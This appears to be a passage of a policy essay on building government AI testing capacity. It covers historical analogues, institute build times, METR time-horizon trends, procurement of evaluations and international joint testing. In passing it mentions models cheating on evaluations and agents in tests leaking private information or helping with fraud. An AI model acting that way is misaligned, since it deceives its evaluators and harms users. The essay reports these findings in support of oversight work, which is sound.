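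The wartime laboratories made things that their customers wanted, and a pilot could see whether his radar found the submarine. When an AI test goes well, a company fixes a flaw or a minister makes a better decision, but outsiders may never learn of it, which makes the tester's budget hard to defend. Of the six bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment did the most similar work, since it produced advice, and it was the only one that a legislature closed.

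The government was also buying from private firms, which gave it bargaining power that the AI institutes lack. Even so, several firms refused to sign OSRD's first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any inventions, and OSRD had to offer new terms that gave contractors the first right to a patent. The Vaccine Taskforce could pay hundreds of millions of pounds in advance, while an AI institute can offer a developer little except a free inspection, which might produce embarrassing results. But governments buy a lot of AI for their own use, and could make access for their testers a condition of those contracts.

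The institutes also compete for staff with the companies they examine. OSRD paid companies and universities to lend their best people, so its contractors gained from its growth. By contrast, when an engineer leaves an AI company to test its models, the company's only possible gain is a better-informed inspector.

The wartime US search for malaria drugs escapes much of this criticism. After Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply of quinine, the standard treatment for malaria. Gross and Sampat describe how OSRD's medical branch collected information on possible substitutes from more than 100 companies and institutions and supported research or tests on over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. Many of the companies never signed a formal contract but shared their compounds in confidence, under categories that protected their commercial interests. Officials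 argued throughout about whether this gave away too much. The AI institutes today also test private products on a voluntary basis and face the same dispute over secrecy.

The malaria programme's most useful wartime result came from testing atabrine, a drug already on sale. Soldiers disliked it because of its side effects. Once researchers had established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, commanders could insist on it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. Chloroquine, the programme's best new drug, arrived too late for the war.

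The malaria scheme is still only a partial match. The companies expected the Army to buy whatever worked, and researchers ran some of OSRD's medical trials on prisoners and people in institutions, which no ethics board would now allow. But the scheme shows that a government can get useful results by quickly examining other people's products, without building anything itself.

### The cases that nobody copies

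Politicians tend to copy programmes that worked, so the familiar examples make rapid building look more reliable than it is. One of OSRD's failures was synthetic penicillin, which scientists promised within months but did not manage to make during the war. The attempt may have done some harm, because companies hesitated to invest in natural penicillin plants that a synthetic version might soon make worthless.

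The Vaccine Taskforce could easily have become a warning instead of a model. In June 2020 officials put the chance of developing a vaccine and delivering it on schedule at between 26% and 77%. If the vaccines had failed, people would now remember the £914 million, even though Bingham's team would have been just as fast and well organised.

Participants wrote many of the accounts, too. Gross and Sampat caution that the men who ran OSRD had policies to promote when they described its success. The UK Vaccine Taskforce published its own end-of-year report, with an introduction by a scientist whom Bingham had asked to review its strategy.

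The best case to compare with the Vaccine Taskforce is NHS Test and Trace, which the British government set up a month later to find and isolate people with Covid-19. Both responded to the same emergency, had a head brought in from outside with access to the prime minister, and could buy quickly. Test and Trace had a budget of £37 billion over two years, several times what the Taskforce expected to spend, but in March 2021 a parliamentary committee could find no clear evidence of how effective it had been. Test and Trace had to run a huge service that depended on millions of people following instructions. The Taskforce had to choose well among a few companies' products, which a small team of experts could do. In that respect at least, an AI testing unit is more like the Taskforce.

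## Whether state capacity can keep pace with AI

A testing unit is ready in time if

build time + time lost to reversals < time until it is needed.

Reversals are the months a unit spends without instructions, a director or staff after something has gone wrong. Build time depends on what the government wants, because arranging a second opinion on new models takes much less time than gaining the power to make companies hand those models over.

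### Needs two, five and ten years away

The US center's history gives a rough idea of how much working time reversals take up. The center waited 134 days in early 2025 for the Trump administration to decide its future, and it spent at least 111 days in 2026 without a permanent director. Together these periods make up 22% of the 1,130 days from its announcement to 5 December 2026. That figure overstates the time lost for testing, which continued throughout, and may understate it for publishing, which the administration has restricted since June. A unit that lost time at the same rate would have about 19 usable months in the next two years, 47 in the next five and 94 in the next ten.

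| What the government wants | Build time | Ready in 2 years? | In 5 years? | In 10 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pre-deployment test | 9 months (UK), 12 months (US) | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-year budget | 26 months (UK) | no | yes | yes |
| About 90 technical staff | 28 months (UK) | no | yes | yes |
| Legal power over companies | 63 months (EU) | no | no | yes |

A government that starts today can therefore expect to have a small team within two years, testing models with the developers' permission, and can have a large team within five. Legal power takes the longest to get, although a legislature with a draft ready could move faster than the EU, as South Korea's did.

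Setbacks as large as those in the US would not change any answer in the table, but losing the whole team would. A unit that took 28 months to reach 90 staff, lost them all and rebuilt at the same pace would be back at 90 after 56 months, which leaves only four months of a five-year period for any other delays. The US center came close to such a loss in February 2025.

Short deadlines are hardest for countries that start late. A country that announced its first AI safety unit on 5 December 2026 would run its first pre-deployment test around 18 September 2027 if it moved as fast as Britain did, or around 26 November 2027 if it moved as fast as the United States did.

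### Doubling times

These answers assume that the job stays the same size while the unit grows. AI keeps improving, so it is tempting to compare the two rates of growth. The usual measure is the doubling time:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(later figure ÷ earlier figure)

The UK institute grew from 23 technical staff in February 2024 to about 90 in August 2025, a ratio of 3.9 over 18 months. Its doubling time was therefore 18 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.9, or about nine months, where ln is the natural logarithm. Extending the period to October 2026, when the institute reported more than 100, gives a doubling time of at most 15 months. The formula isn't useful for the US center because its staff has hardly grown since 2024.

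For AI, the best-known series comes from METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals. It estimates how long each of its test tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and that the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

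METR (2026) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months. The shorter figure probably describes only recent models.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time |
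|---|---|---|
| UK institute's technical staff | February 2024 to August 2025 | 9 months |
| UK institute's technical staff | February 2024 to October 2026 | 15 months at most |
| Length of tasks AI completes | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months |
| Length of tasks AI completes | recent models | about 4 months |

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. Those two points give a doubling time of two months. But the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the same calculation could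 give a doubling time anywhere from three weeks to two and a half years.

The errors matter less over the whole series. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

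### Why staff and task length are not comparable

If both rates held for five years, the British institute would have 16 times as many technical staff and AI would complete tasks almost 33,000 times as long. The number of testers doesn't need to grow in proportion to task length, because the same team can set both one-hour and ten-hour tasks.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder for AI than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them half an hour. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. A single doubling time hides this difference because both are tenfold increases.

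A fairer comparison is between the time needed to test one new model and the interval between releases. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but staff also have to set up access, restart broken runs and check whether the model cheated. The UK institute's automated tests take about as long as METR's measurement, and its full sequence might take eight weeks if the expert red-teaming lasts four.

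If five developers each released a model every 11 weeks, the gap between the two Claude Opus versions, a new model would arrive about every 2.2 weeks. One team could just keep up if it spent two weeks running automated tests on each model, but the full eight-week sequence would need four teams working at once. At eight people per team, that is 32 people, roughly the whole staff of the US center and about a third of the British institute's technical staff.

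By this measure Britain is keeping up fairly comfortably, at least with the models that developers agree to share. The calculation leaves out models that companies use only internally, which the British institute's directors worried about in their November letter. It also assumes that the tests already exist.

That assumption is becoming harder to satisfy. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. A new set with tasks ten times as long, up to 160 hours, would last about 13 months if horizons double every four months, and 23 months if they double every seven. An expert would also need four working weeks to attempt each 160-hour task once. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and had estimated the rest.

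*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A government could therefore have enough people to test every new model and still fall behind because it takes too long to write tests that the models don't already pass.

### The argument for starting early

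The case for building capacity before anyone is sure of needing it has three premises.

1. To oversee AI, a government needs experts who are already in place when a danger appears.
2. Assembling those experts takes years.
3. AI may become dangerous sooner than that.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025) that AI could speed up research, including research on AI itself, so much that a century of technological progress happens in a few years. Governments would then have to make one consequential, hard-to-reverse decision after another. If a century's progress took five years, about fifteen years of progress at the old rate would happen in the nine months a government spent building technical capacity. But governments could hire outside experts, such as METR, for much of the work that needs no secret information.

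The second premise is too strong, because Britain and the United States both ran a first pre-deployment test within a year. It does hold for a large team, a secure budget and legal powers, so the argument better supports starting on those early than the claim that a late starter can do nothing.

For the third premise, the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than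 the world's best human team without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If the forecast is right, a government that starts building capacity now may get its first test results after the predicted event. The forecast was published quickly, with an acknowledgement that its modelling might contain errors. It also moved this far on one company's figures, so it could move back.

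But the premise is only that AI *may* advance before governments are ready, so it requires a reasonable chance of that happening, not a confident date. A unit of British size costs about £60 million a year, so starting five years too early would waste £300 million. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the country needs the unit during those years, starting early covers its cost if the unit would then prevent £3 billion of damage. That is a small amount for a national disaster, but the calculation assumes the unit can prevent damage as well as predict it.

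#### States can surge in a crisis

Governments have built expertise within months when they had to, as in the wartime and vaccine cases, so a minister might reasonably wait for a clear warning.

But the fast cases all had something to build on. For AI testing, that would be the small unit that the minister has put off creating. The warning also has to come several months before the damage, and it may not. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six combined, according to the transcript published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). November's count was therefore more than six times the earlier monthly average. A government that began hiring in response would have had nobody to consult for most of the following year.

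Burnham could consult the institute that Sunak had founded three years earlier, and he credited his predecessor for it. A surge is a poor way to start a unit, though it works well for enlarging one that is already effective.

#### AI tools could do the testers' work

If AI can write most software, it can presumably also write and run tests, so a small team with good tools might do the work of a large one. For example, ErnestScribbler, a single person with no evident institutional backing, re-examined METR's trend, one of the field's most influential measurements, using code written almost entirely by AI.

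AI is less help with deciding what to test. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers judged none of them useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that people cannot always leave the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. A testing tool built on the model being tested, or on a closely related one, may also share that model's faults.

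Tools will probably shorten the one or two weeks that METR spends on each model, much of which is engineering. They also speed up developers, so testers narrow the gap only where the tools help them more than they help developers. Governments should buy the tools and expect to need fewer engineers per test. They will still need people who can tell a good test from a bad one, who are the hardest to hire.

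#### Expertise without authority changes little

A testing unit can fully understand a danger and have no power to act on it. METR's examination of Anthropic shows the problem even for testers with unusually good access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, but readers could not check the reasoning.

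Burnham's response to his institute's letter is another example. He wants safeguards agreed before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist or be close by then. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Burnham's AI minister, meanwhile, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

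Still, METR's conclusions led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within a week, and Byrne questioned the prime minister about the redactions by the end of the month. Earlier in the same hearing, Burnham had suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies, and named the institute as one source of his proposals. Expertise put the subject on the agenda and shaped those proposals.

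This is the strongest objection because it is right about what happens when a company refuses. It is a reason not to leave legislation until after a unit is staffed, since legislation takes longest. But it doesn't justify delaying hiring until the law passes, because a government with new powers and no experts would not know what to demand. Legal powers also can't solve the whole problem, because governments can't require companies to use safety methods that don't exist yet. The Straits Times reported that the institute's letter described current methods as having "significant limitations".

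#### Timelines are long, and haste builds the wrong thing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for longer timelines in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have its effects gradually, as earlier technologies did. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their policy advice: treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, prepare to withstand many kinds of damage, and avoid drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence, because these will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

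Recent company data gives their side some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with internal OpenAI and Google figures on AI performance in real research work. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that matching models managed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Anthropic, which some readers suggested might be far ahead, had not published comparable data.

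A 33-fold error is only about five doublings, so it would delay a given real-world ability by 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and by almost three years if each takes seven. A need that seemed two years away would be nearly four or nearly five years away, which is enough time to build a large team but probably not to pass a law like the EU's. Naam's case for much longer timelines therefore depends on his other finding, that OpenAI's real-world task length grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, and four months is a short period on which to base that conclusion.

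Governments can build the wrong thing when they hurry. The first versions of the EU's AI Act and of the American bill for the center both missed important subjects, and legislators had to amend them. British ministers could switch their taskforce from adoption to safety within weeks because no law had fixed its purpose. That risk is a good reason to keep laws narrow and easy to amend, but a weak reason to delay hiring testers, since a manager can move them to a new subject.

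*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, though for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is unusual, it is especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks. Both sides could support a public testing unit, since measuring what models can do is one of the cheaper ways to reduce uncertainty. They would probably disagree about its size and how much of its work should concern loss of control. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests and said much more such work was needed.

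## What to build first when time may be short

A government that has no testing unit, or whose unit has lost its people, should spend its first months building a small team of testers. This first step is the same whether the government thinks it has one year, three years or ten.

### One, three and ten years

| | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ten testers, mostly borrowed | ten testers, then a three-year budget | ten testers, then a law |
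| Access | voluntary | voluntary while a legal duty is in preparation | legal duty |
| Money | about $5m from existing budgets | a settlement for the whole period | a minimum budget in law |
| Given up | most secret tests, staff who stay | some early test results | fast growth, an easily changed remit |

The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, so ten testers would cost $3.5 million. A ministry can often find $5 million without a new vote, which would leave $1.5 million for contracts and the use of models. A one-year plan should not include work on a bill. The head should start negotiating access in the first week, as London did, and let the team practise on open models in the meantime.

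A team of ten can't test everything. According to UK AISI's article *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's institute, INESIA, recommends starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change it. INESIA would then run light tests and look deeper only where the results give a reason to.

If a government has three years, securing the budget is the second step. The UK institute needed 28 months to reach about 90 technical staff, and few researchers will leave a company for a job whose funding ends in March. The head will spend much of the first year recruiting, so the unit will produce fewer tests. A short bill on access, introduced in the first six months, has a fair chance of taking effect before the three years are up.

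A government should hire testers before it passes a law, because they can tell legislators which subjects a draft has missed. This applies even under a ten-year plan, which leaves time for a proper statute, a pay scale and grants for doctoral students.

A government that plans for ten years but has only one may end up with a good bill and no test results. That is worse than planning for one year and having ten, when the government loses its borrowed staff and has to replace them, a manageable problem that London dealt with in the winter of 2023–24. Starting with testers protects against the worse mistake and lets ministers put off the argument about timelines for about six months.

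A government that is rebuilding should first call the people who left, since they know the old tests and some may still hold clearances. The US center is in better shape. It most needs a permanent director and permission to publish, and neither costs much.

### Buying tests

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to get tests built: a government can build them itself, hire contractors, give grants or leave the work to AI companies. The UK institute hired contractors almost from the start. Contracts Finder (2024), a government register, lists a £235,084 contract from February 2024 for eight weeks of work on biology tests. The ministry, DSIT, awarded it directly, without a competition. In March 2024 DSIT published two more direct awards, £160,750 for expert red-teaming (*Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*) and £148,897 for chemistry tests (*Automated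 benchmarking and red line knowledge identification (Chem)*). For both March awards, officials wrote that only one supplier could do the work.

Competitive tendering took much longer. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) advertised for more help with chemistry and biology on 13 August 2024. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records that the ministry received three bids and signed a £950,000 contract with Deloitte 181 days after the advertisement. The EU was no faster. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender in six parts, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gave the deadline for bids as 25 August 2025. On 2 February 2026, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that a consortium led by the non-profit FAR.AI had won the three-year contract for the part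 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A list of approved suppliers avoids most of this delay. In October 2024 the British ministry used one to choose a firm to run a £2.3 million fund for outside evaluations, and made the award 12 days after bids closed, according to DSIT (2025). NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* describes a similar arrangement for the US center's pre-deployment tests. In August 2025 NIST signed agreements with five firms that let it order up to $3 million of work, with options to extend the agreements until 2030, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's notice of the same title.

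Governments often buy from the same few suppliers. SecureBio, a member of FAR.AI's consortium, had already won work from the US center (SecureBio, 2026). Another member, SaferAI, reviewed the UK institute's risk assessment methods for £63,543, according to DSIT's *Justification* (2025). Deloitte has chemistry contracts on both sides of the Atlantic. Sharing suppliers spreads good methods without diplomacy, but it could also put the same mistake into three governments' tests. Suppliers are easier to find in other subjects. The UK institute got 18 bids when it sought a partner for cyber and autonomy tests in 2025, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

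### Scale AI and the twenty months

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a company best known for preparing training data, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* said developers of any size could volunteer for the new tests, which might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. The company argued that without such partners, governments would have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive. It promised more details "in the coming weeks". The first benchmark, DualChem, covered chemistry and came out on 28 October 2026.

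Neither side has publicly explained why it took twenty months. Writing and checking the questions took some of that time. If a chemist needs four hours to write a question and a reviewer needs two to check it, 600 questions take 3,600 hours, or about four months for six people. Scale also ran a study with chemistry graduates, tested more than 30 models and wrote a paper. Ten or eleven months would be reasonable for all of this work, which leaves nine or ten months unexplained.

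Politics probably accounted for three or four of those. The institute had no current mission until Lutnick renamed it on 3 June 2025. Ten days later, Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that Meta had bought 49% of Scale and was hiring its chief executive. The San Francisco Chronicle (2025) reported that Scale then cut jobs, although it planned to hire for its government business later that year. The administration paused the center's public reports in June 2026, which may also have held up a finished test, but there is no direct evidence of this.

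The partners also seem to have announced the agreement before choosing a subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government picked chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner, so the center had no payment to withhold if the work ran late.

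An ordinary contract might not have been much faster. Deloitte's took six months to sign, so eleven months of work would have brought the total to seventeen months. The twenty months also include the time up to publication, and the center may have had usable questions well before then.

The DualChem test looks useful. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that help from a model raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32% to 48%. The average model scored about 50% alone, so the participants did roughly as well as they would have by copying its answers. Models' ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, though, so a high score shows skill at sensitive chemistry, not the ability to make a weapon.

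Scale's independence is a bigger problem than its speed. When the institute chose Scale, the company served many rival developers, and four months later one of them, Meta, owned nearly half of it. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reported worries that Meta could learn about its competitors' plans. Meta's shares carry no votes, and there is no sign that Meta influenced DualChem. But Fenkell says the questions have to stay hidden from models, and Scale, which keeps them hidden, also sells training data. A government should keep its own copy of any test it helps to build, and the right to move the work elsewhere if the evaluator's ownership changes.

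### What the international network produced

Nine countries and the EU began meeting in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Shortly beforehand, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) hoped in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members would share test results to avoid repeating each other's work. But they noted that companies might refuse to sign agreements with an institute that passes results on, and that governments might not want to share findings about national security.

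The members have mostly shared methods instead. In their first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three public tests. They chose the tests to compare procedures, knowing that at least two were probably too easy. On school mathematics, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run and 96.4% in the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the differences to length limits and to how each team's software read the model's answers. After correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%. On a reading test, scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, partly because the teams gave the model different instructions. Those gaps between teams are larger than the 2.5 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its best rival on that autumn's public cyber challenges.

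For the second exercise, in February 2025, members prepared 6,000 translated prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. Human reviewers found errors in the automated marking, especially in languages such as Telugu and Farsi. For the cyber part, members agreed in advance to use the British software, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review, but gives no figures.

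The third exercise, in mid-2025, was the largest, although UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States as a participant. Testers gave AI agents about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether the agents would leak private information or help with fraud. The better of two models behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language. In a separate cyber test, agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

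In December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, also after a wait of twenty months. The guide leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents.

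Pooling work probably saved time on translation, which would have been harder for any single institute. It may also have helped newcomers. Australia ran tests in the second and third exercises before it announced its own institute, which could be one reason its testers started so quickly in 2026. But none of the exercises was meant to judge a new model, and Britain's direct help to Washington in 2024 did more for that purpose. A new unit should join the network for training and tools, and ask one experienced institute for direct help.

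### Reserves, AI markers and experts inside companies

A reserve of vetted experts on call, like the one Trump ordered officials to start planning in June 2026, is still mostly a proposal. Finding, vetting and training the members would probably take a year, after which a unit could call them up within days or weeks. Paying forty experts $1,500 a day for ten days of training a year would cost $600,000 annually. But their employers will want them in the same emergency, and some of those employers may be the companies being tested. A reserve is therefore better for enlarging a unit than for replacing one.

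AI systems can already run tests, and in many they also mark the answers. In the network's third exercise, two AI markers disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Newer models are probably better at this, but a unit has to check. The network's guide recommends comparing the machine's marks with human ones on a representative sample. The sample size is roughly

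n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected rate of disagreement and e is the margin of error, at 95% confidence. With p at 25% and e at 5 points, people have to read about 290 transcripts. Out of 1,500, that saves four-fifths of the reading. The saving shrinks quickly if the unit has to repeat the check for every language and type of task. The guide also warns that automatic marking tempts testers to measure whatever a machine can mark easily.

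Burnham's idea of placing independent experts inside AI companies is the most promising way to see models that companies use only internally. American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and rotate them so that they don't grow too close to the operators. Without a law, though, an AI company could send the experts home or restrict what they report, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Any agreement with a company should specify what the experts can tell ministers without its consent.

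The table compares the five methods. The lead times and costs for reserves and placements are estimates.

| Method | Lead time | Cost | Reliability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | weeks by direct award, about six months by competition | about £150,000 to £5m a contract | good for well-defined tests | easy to end, but the expertise stays with the firm |
| Pooled work | a few months per exercise | mostly staff time | good for methods, poor for new models | easy |
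| Expert reserve | a year, then days or weeks | under $1m a year | unproven | easy, but clearances lapse |
| AI-run tests | days | tokens and human checking | good for running tests, uneven for marking | very easy |
| Experts inside companies | a few months | salaries and vetting | good if the company cooperates | either side can end it |

None of the five replaces the first ten testers, because each needs somebody in government who can write the order, check the work and explain the result to a minister.

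### Other strategies

Some people would go further and put everything into a small expert team at once. Good researchers attract others, and a team that can show a minister a dangerous result will more easily get funding and legislation. London's first six months support this view, but some people left early, and a team of ten that loses its two best people may have no one left who understands half its tests. Starting this way is still right, as long as someone begins work on the budget before the first secondments end.

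The case for building slowly for permanence is that a unit with legal powers doesn't depend on companies' goodwill, and little is lost by waiting for those powers if AI develops gradually. But permanence has been hard to achieve, since the Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it was established by statute.

A third group would spend the money on outside bodies, because a new government can't close them by reorganising its departments. Non-profits were testing models before any government was, and DualChem survived every change at the US center. Britain has also signed a £10.5 million contract for a Centre for AI Measurement that runs until March 2030, past the next general election, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*. But ministers can still decline to renew a contract, and an outside body can change owners sooner than a country changes government, as happened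 with Scale. Most outside testers also can't see secret information. Perhaps a fifth of a unit's budget should go to outside bodies, mainly for specialist tests that the unit can rerun itself.

### Signs that a new unit is failing

These dates are for a unit announced on 1 January 2027. They are slightly more generous than the British record where there is one.

- **1 April 2027:** The unit has no head, or its head has no money to spend. Hogarth had both within 55 days.
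- **1 July 2027:** Fewer than five people can run a test, counting borrowed staff.
- **1 August 2027:** The unit hasn't finished a test of an open model, for which it needs nobody's permission.
- **1 January 2028:** No developer has let it test an unreleased model.
- **1 July 2028:** The borrowed staff have left without replacements, or the unit is still using only its first year's tests.
- **1 April 2029:** It still has no budget beyond the current year.
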